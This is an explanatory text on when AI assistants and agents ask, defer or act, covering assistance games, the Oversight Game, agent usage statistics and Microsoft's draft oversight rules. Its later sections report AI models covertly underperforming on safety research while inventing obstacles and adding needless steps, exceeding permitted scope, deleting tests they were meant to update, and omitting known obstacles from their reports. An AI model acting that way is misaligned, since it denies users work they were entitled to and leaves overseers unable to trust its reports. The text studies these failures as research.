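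The assistant can solve this problem by telling the human which code it has. The human can then allow only the two combinations that work, which raises the average payoff to 2, and the assistant can always ask. Garber and colleagues proved that whenever the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, there is an optimal solution in which it always defers. Partial remedies are less reliable. In some games, the assistant defers less when it can send a few more messages, and the same can happen when the human knows more. In a version of the file example with three operating systems, the best assistant always asks if the human knows only the first digit of the version number. If the human knows the full number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant runs one type of code without asking.

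A designer might accept this, since bypassing the human raises the shared payoff. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may not capture everything people value, so an assistant that maximises it could bypass people when it shouldn't. They also don't know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

Their model has a single round and assumes that asking for human feedback doesn't lower the payoff. They cite Freedman and Gleave (2022), who showed that the main results of the original off-switch game require this assumption. In the earlier example, when the agent is 99% sure that its action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.9. If asking lowers the payoff by more than 0.2, the agent should act without asking. Interrupting a busy teacher takes up their time, so an agent that accounts for this will sometimes skip a question that might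 have prevented a disaster.

### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in small worlds with at most about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled them up to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten block types, counting air. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the building and lose a point for each wrong one.

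An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, barely helped. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions and choose one. Training the assistant also required a simulated human, which the researchers built from recordings of five people and a planning algorithm.

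AssistanceZero's assistant reduced the number of building actions a simulated human needed from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced it only to 241. In a study with real people, participants rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero's assistant at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert.

The Minecraft assistant also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others itself. It treated breaking the block as evidence about the plan, so the human didn't have to repeat the correction for every block. HG-DAgger would have recorded the same action as an example to copy.

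One failed attempt to improve PPO shows why the reward has to be shared. The researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, and warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to keep the human from building so that it could do the work itself. A robot arm that earned points only for mugs it delivered alone would have a similar reason to prevent takeovers.

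These experiments don't test the objections to the off-switch game. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's expectations suited the task, and nobody tried to switch it off. The assistant also couldn't ask questions in words. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in assistance games, with each message as a move. They expect this to encourage clarification questions, but leave the training to future work.

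In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who play repeatedly while the human's preferences change. They give the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee for this setting. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. The guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm too, which real teachers won't do exactly.

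### The Oversight Game

An agent may also learn to defer without being uncertain about anyone's preferences. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a layer to a trained agent without changing the agent itself. At each step, the agent proposes an action, and the layer chooses whether to play (act) or ask. At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
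|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can approve it, replace it or shut the agent down |

Oversight has an effect only when the agent asks and the human chooses to oversee. If the agent acts without asking, the human can't intervene, even if they are watching. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to model situations where forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible and safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

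Their first theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to playing in one situation while everything else stays the same. If the switch doesn't reduce the agent's expected reward, it doesn't reduce the human's either. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **A shared potential.** Each side's expected reward is the sum of a quantity Φ that both share and a private remainder that its own choices can't affect.
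- **A burden of asking.** The human's private remainder doesn't fall when the agent stops asking.

Suppose the agent gains 3 by no longer asking. Its own remainder can't have changed, so Φ must have risen by 3. The human's remainder hasn't fallen, so the human gains at least 3 as well. The second assumption, that the human's remainder doesn't fall when the agent stops asking, would fail if the human benefited from the questions themselves, for example because a teacher could tell from them what the arm had learned.

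The easiest way to meet both assumptions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, as Overman and Bayati did in their main experiments. The theorem is then trivial, since whatever is good for one is good for the other. If their expected rewards differ by at most δ, a weaker version guarantees that the human benefits from any switch that gains the agent more than 2δ. The difficult part is therefore writing a reward that reflects what the human cares about. In these experiments, the designer had to specify which actions or steps were dangerous. If nobody has listed carrying coffee over a power strip as unsafe, the agent has no reason to ask before doing it.

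In a simulated grid, the underlying agent had learned a route before the researchers put lava in its way. The penalty was 50 points for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If oversight always prevents the unsafe step, it is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.4%. The simulated human knew only how to avoid the lava and replaced dangerous steps with random safe ones. After training, the agent reached its goal without touching the lava, and both sides chose to intervene in about 28% of steps.

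Overman and Bayati also tested the method on tool-use tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Language models played both the agent and the human, and they learned together from the same reward. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the steps marked as risky and 3.9% of those marked as safe. Two programs can therefore learn when to coordinate, but a person might respond slowly or approve a request without reading it.

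The rule against uninvited intervention also limits the game's usefulness for a robot arm. If the layer has learned to act without asking near the laptop and the mug starts to tip, a teacher who sees it cannot intervene. A designer could use the game to teach the arm when to ask, but should still give the teacher a joystick that works even when the arm has not asked.

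## The same patterns in agents built on language models

In the tool-use tasks that Overman and Bayati tested, a language model replaced the arm and sent commands to a smart lock instead of moving a mug. Such an agent reads an instruction, writes a command, reads the result and writes the next command, until it finishes or stops. It may edit files, run programs in a terminal or click through web pages. Its teacher, whom most sources call the user, rarely demonstrates a task ten times. The user usually gives the agent a sentence or two of instructions, and sometimes a few examples or a recording of someone doing the work.

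### From the joystick to the terminal

Each step of the episode at the table has a counterpart in software:

| Step | Robot arm | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification question | Asks how much room to leave | Asks which of two customer lists the user means |
| Approval request | Announces a movement and waits | Shows a command and waits for permission to run it |
| Takeover | The teacher grabs the joystick | The user stops the agent and works in the browser or terminal |
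| Handback | The arm resumes the carry | The user tells the agent to go on |
| Learning | A program retrains the policy | The correction stays in the conversation or in a file of standing instructions |

Approval requests are more useful for agents built on language models than for robots, because a user can read the exact command before it runs but can't tell from a list of joint angles whether a robot's movement will wobble.

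Takeovers in the strict sense seem to be less common. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The developers rewrote fewer than a tenth of the agents' lines themselves. But they answered about 46% of the agents' turns with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. (A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and its next stop.)

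After a user takes over, the agent has to check the current state of its environment before it resumes. If the user has renamed a file, a command the agent planned earlier may fail or change the wrong file, much as a robot's leftover action chunk no longer fits the scene.

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) gives a robot two tools, adapted from coding agents, for communicating with the user. One asks the user a question and waits for the answer. The other only notifies the user, for example that a long action is starting, while the robot carries on. The robot is meant to check its own records and cameras before asking a question.

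Waiting for an answer wastes a lot of time when a task runs for hours and the user has gone to do something else. If the agent asks a question after ten minutes and the user comes back after two hours, the agent sits idle for 110 minutes. A designer can have the agent ask before the user leaves, or let it keep working on the parts that don't depend on the answer, though a robot arm holding a mug can't keep working in this way.

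### What a recorded workflow leaves open

Suppose an office worker records herself approving three invoices, each for less than €500 and from a familiar supplier, and rejecting a fourth for €900 from a new supplier. The recording doesn't show whether the amount or the supplier mattered, just as ten carries didn't show how the teacher felt about the laptop.

A software agent can investigate this more easily than a robot arm can. It can apply both rules to last year's invoices without paying any of them, list the invoices where the rules give different results, and ask about one, such as a €200 invoice from a new supplier. If the rules give the same result for every invoice, the agent can postpone the question.

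The agent can still miss the real rule, like the arm that had no power strip on its list. If the worker rejected the fourth invoice because she remembered paying it in March, both rules are wrong, and the agent can't tell that from the screen.

### How often agents ask and users interrupt

Two studies from 2026 give figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* covers interactive use from late 2025 to early 2026. In the other study, SWE-chat, about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, and the SWE-chat figures below for questions and interruptions use only that part.

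| | Anthropic | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a turn | 45 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Over 45 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | 3.5% to 5.2% |
| Turns in which the agent asks for clarification | More than the user interrupts, on complex tasks | 3.0% to 3.2% |

The studies disagree about which happens more often. Anthropic concludes that Claude Code limits its own autonomy by stopping to consult people, while Baumann and colleagues conclude that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to seek guidance. The results may differ because the developers in SWE-chat are early adopters with public projects, who may write different instructions from the average user. The teams may also have defined questions differently. Anthropic counts stops to gather test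 results, which make up 21% of the total and aren't all about what the user wants.

Neither rate shows whether the agent asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges this about its finding that Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. SWE-chat has about 15 pushbacks for every question, but not every pushback reflects a missed request for clarification. Some are reports that the code didn't work, which a question about the goal would not have prevented.

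The reasons for stopping are more informative. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 stops by the agent and 500,000 interruptions by users:

- Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to clarify a vague request (13%), so nearly half of its stops concerned what the user wanted.
- Another 33% concerned missing information or access, such as test results or a password, and 11% were requests for approval.
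- Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements.

The list of common reasons for stopping doesn't include the agent being unable to do the work well enough. The list isn't exhaustive, but it suggests that these agents ask about unclear goals far more readily than they report lacking a skill, which users then discover themselves.

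Logs also miss unwanted agent behavior when developers fix the code without comment. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, counts an agent's departure from what the developer wanted only if the developer visibly corrected it. A lack of correction in these logs is therefore ambiguous, as it is when a teacher is distracted.

Benchmarks can supply information missing from the logs, because the assessor knows what the user left out. HiL-Bench did this for programming tasks with missing information. Baumann and colleagues name two newer benchmarks, SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT, that base simulated users on SWE-chat sessions. An assessor can test an agent on the same vague request many times with a simulated user, but a simulated user that doesn't lose patience as a person would will make an agent that asks too many questions look better than it is.

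### Replacing the person who approves

By default, Claude Code requests approval for every action. New users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, so Anthropic believes they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In robotics terms, this is a shift from robot-gated to human-gated control. It works only if users are watching, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes they miss.

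There is a good reason to drop the approvals. The programmer Simon Willison argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, and the newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that people approve 93% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since most commands are probably harmless. A better test would be to slip in a few harmful commands and count how many people approve them.

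Some products therefore use a program to approve actions in the user's place. Cursor, a coding tool, uses a classifier that blocks risky actions and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try a narrower action. About 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. Willison considers Anthropic's similar feature better than constant approvals, but notes that it would have missed 11% of cases.

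A program can also answer questions in the user's place. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a team of agents translated six programs from C to Rust and raised 125 issues that needed a decision. Another agent settled 96 of them for the user. The other 29 took the user about five minutes each, or nearly two and a half hours in total. At that rate, all 125 would have taken more than ten hours. Of the 29, 17 concerned what the user expected of the result or the process, such as whether tests could fail. In another six, an agent had strayed from its task. One had deleted 21 tests it was supposed to update.

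The saving is real, but the delegate can only guess at wishes that the user never expressed. If it guesses wrong, the user doesn't learn that a question came up.

### Act, look or ask

Chen and colleagues list irreversibility as one of five constraints that distinguish robots from agents that operate computers. A robot cannot undo a coffee spill, but a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. According to Anthropic, only 0.8% of the actions that agents take through its public interface appear irreversible; one example is sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a task with 200 actions would contain 1.6 irreversible ones on average. If irreversible actions were spread at random, about 80% of such tasks would contain at least one.

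An agent can therefore save its questions for the actions that need them, by weighing explicit costs as Derner's method does. Let p be the probability that it has understood the user correctly, C the cost of a wrong action and q the cost of a question. Asking is better than acting when

(1 − p) × C > q, or p < 1 − q / C.

C, the loss from a wrong action, is larger when the action is harder to undo. Suppose a user tells an agent to remove the old customer list from a shared folder, and two files fit the description. Using invented figures, say that a question takes 2 minutes of the user's time. Moving the wrong file to the trash takes 5, because the user has to restore it, and permanently deleting the wrong file takes 600. The agent can also look inside the files, which takes 0.1 minutes and settles which one the user meant in 80% of cases. In the other 20%, the agent is as unsure as before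 and either asks or acts without asking, whichever it expects to take less of the user's time.

| Action and confidence | Act now | Ask now | Look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trash, 90% sure | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Trash, 99% sure | 0.05 | 2 | 0.11 |
| Permanent deletion, 90% sure | 60 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Permanent deletion, 99% sure | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |

If the agent is 90% confident about which file the user meant, it should look first and, if that doesn't help, move the likelier file to the trash without asking. Before a permanent deletion, it should look and then ask if any doubt remains, even at 99% confidence. If it can't look, it should ask about moving a file to the trash only below 60% confidence, and about permanent deletion below 99.7%. The reversible version of the action is often the best choice, if the user's instruction allows it.

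An action is reversible only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If there is a 5% chance that nobody notices before the trash empties automatically, the average time lost to a mistake rises from 5 minutes to about 35, and the agent should ask whenever it is less than 94% sure. If telling the user which file it moved cuts that chance to one in 1,000, the agent needs to ask only when it is less than 64% sure.

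An agent's actions also become harder to undo the longer it works unwatched. A renamed database column takes seconds to change back at first, but after three hours the agent may have written twenty programs that use the new name. For long tasks, a designer should base C on when the user is likely to check the work.

The rule also needs an honest estimate of p. A robot-gated system such as ThriftyDAgger computes novelty and risk outside the policy. A language-model agent usually decides for itself whether to ask, so training can encourage or suppress its questions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the user's limits. It could continue without asking permission, and its accounts of what it had done were less reliable. OpenAI dropped the release. Its head of safety systems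 said it is hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles.

### When the agent doesn't report a problem

When an agent asks for help, it is reporting its own difficulties, and that report may be inaccurate. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had done worse work on some safety research tasks without saying so. The company's researchers had seen the model add unnecessary preparations, abandon solutions that worked and report obstacles that didn't exist. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes one project on sabotage by AI models that made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

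OpenAI tested this with pairs of programming tasks. The two tasks in each pair used the same code, but the names, comments and documentation presented one as safety research and the other as research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the other. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

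OpenAI then removed cases step by step to see what explained the gap:

| Cases left out | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those whose reasoning stated an intention to hold back covertly | 4.7 |
| Also those whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

A user who relied on the model to speak up would have noticed only the refusals, which account for about a sixth of the gap. Searching the model's written reasoning for a stated plan to hold back would have revealed little more. In the off-switch game, a robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to defer to the human, but here the model often had doubts and neither asked nor refused.

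The doubts are a possible warning sign, though a noisy one. In OpenAI's internal use, they appeared in 7.9% of the reasoning records for safety work, while explicit decisions to hold back covertly appeared in 0.25% of tasks. Flagging every doubt would raise about 30 alarms for each such decision, although some of those alarms would catch cases in which the model held back covertly without writing the decision down.

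OpenAI found no evidence that the model was trying to obstruct safety research or hide its abilities, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI researcher who suggests that the model finds these tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse openly. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the automatic graders used in that training rated quiet withholding above both open refusal and full completion. OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader was the cause, but its ratings show how training could teach an agent not to say when it is holding back.

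A model can stay within its authorised scope and still withhold work. OpenAI also tested whether models exceed that scope when a task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra, the model that had withheld work, never did. Its successors haven't clearly become more forthcoming. The system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the GPT-6.2 models as more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from their reports.

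### Rules that apply without a request

Some rules for agents apply whether or not the agent asks for anything. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), a model must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down. It must use only the access it needs, leave its traces visible to auditors and stop when its authorisation expires. Companies and users who deploy the model can't turn off these requirements. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model must fail a task if it can't finish it without breaking a rule.

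The code also comes with tests. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) mentions one in which the user stops a file transfer, and the model must stop without undoing the finished part on its own initiative. If 60 of 100 files have arrived, they stay there until the user decides what to do. This is a sensible rule for takeovers in general, because an agent that cleans up after being told to stop is still acting. But the published examples are synthetic conversations, so they test what the model writes, and a designer still has to check that the transfer ends.

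The code is also only a draft. Microsoft hadn't trained its current models on it, and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. Even then, a model trained to accept shutdown may not always do so. Other software can enforce some of the rules even if the model doesn't follow them, for example by cancelling its passwords when the authorisation expires or ending its process when the user presses stop. A joystick that always works provides a similar safeguard for the arm.

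Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that any violation of the code counts as a failure. If a designer turned that into a training score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, an agent could still score higher by breaking a rule. Suppose 20% of violations go unnoticed and score 1. On an impossible task, an agent would then average 0.2 by breaking the rule and 0 by admitting failure. To make admitting failure the better choice, the designer would have to subtract more than 0.25 for each detected violation.

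No such penalty applies to an agent that breaks no rule but does less without saying so. Preferring failure to rule-breaking could even encourage this. When OpenAI added instructions to be careful, Astra's performance gap grew by 50%. Failing a task is safe only if the agent also reports the failure. Since its report may be missing or wrong, an assessor needs a check like OpenAI's matched tasks, which measure the work itself against a list the agent can't see.
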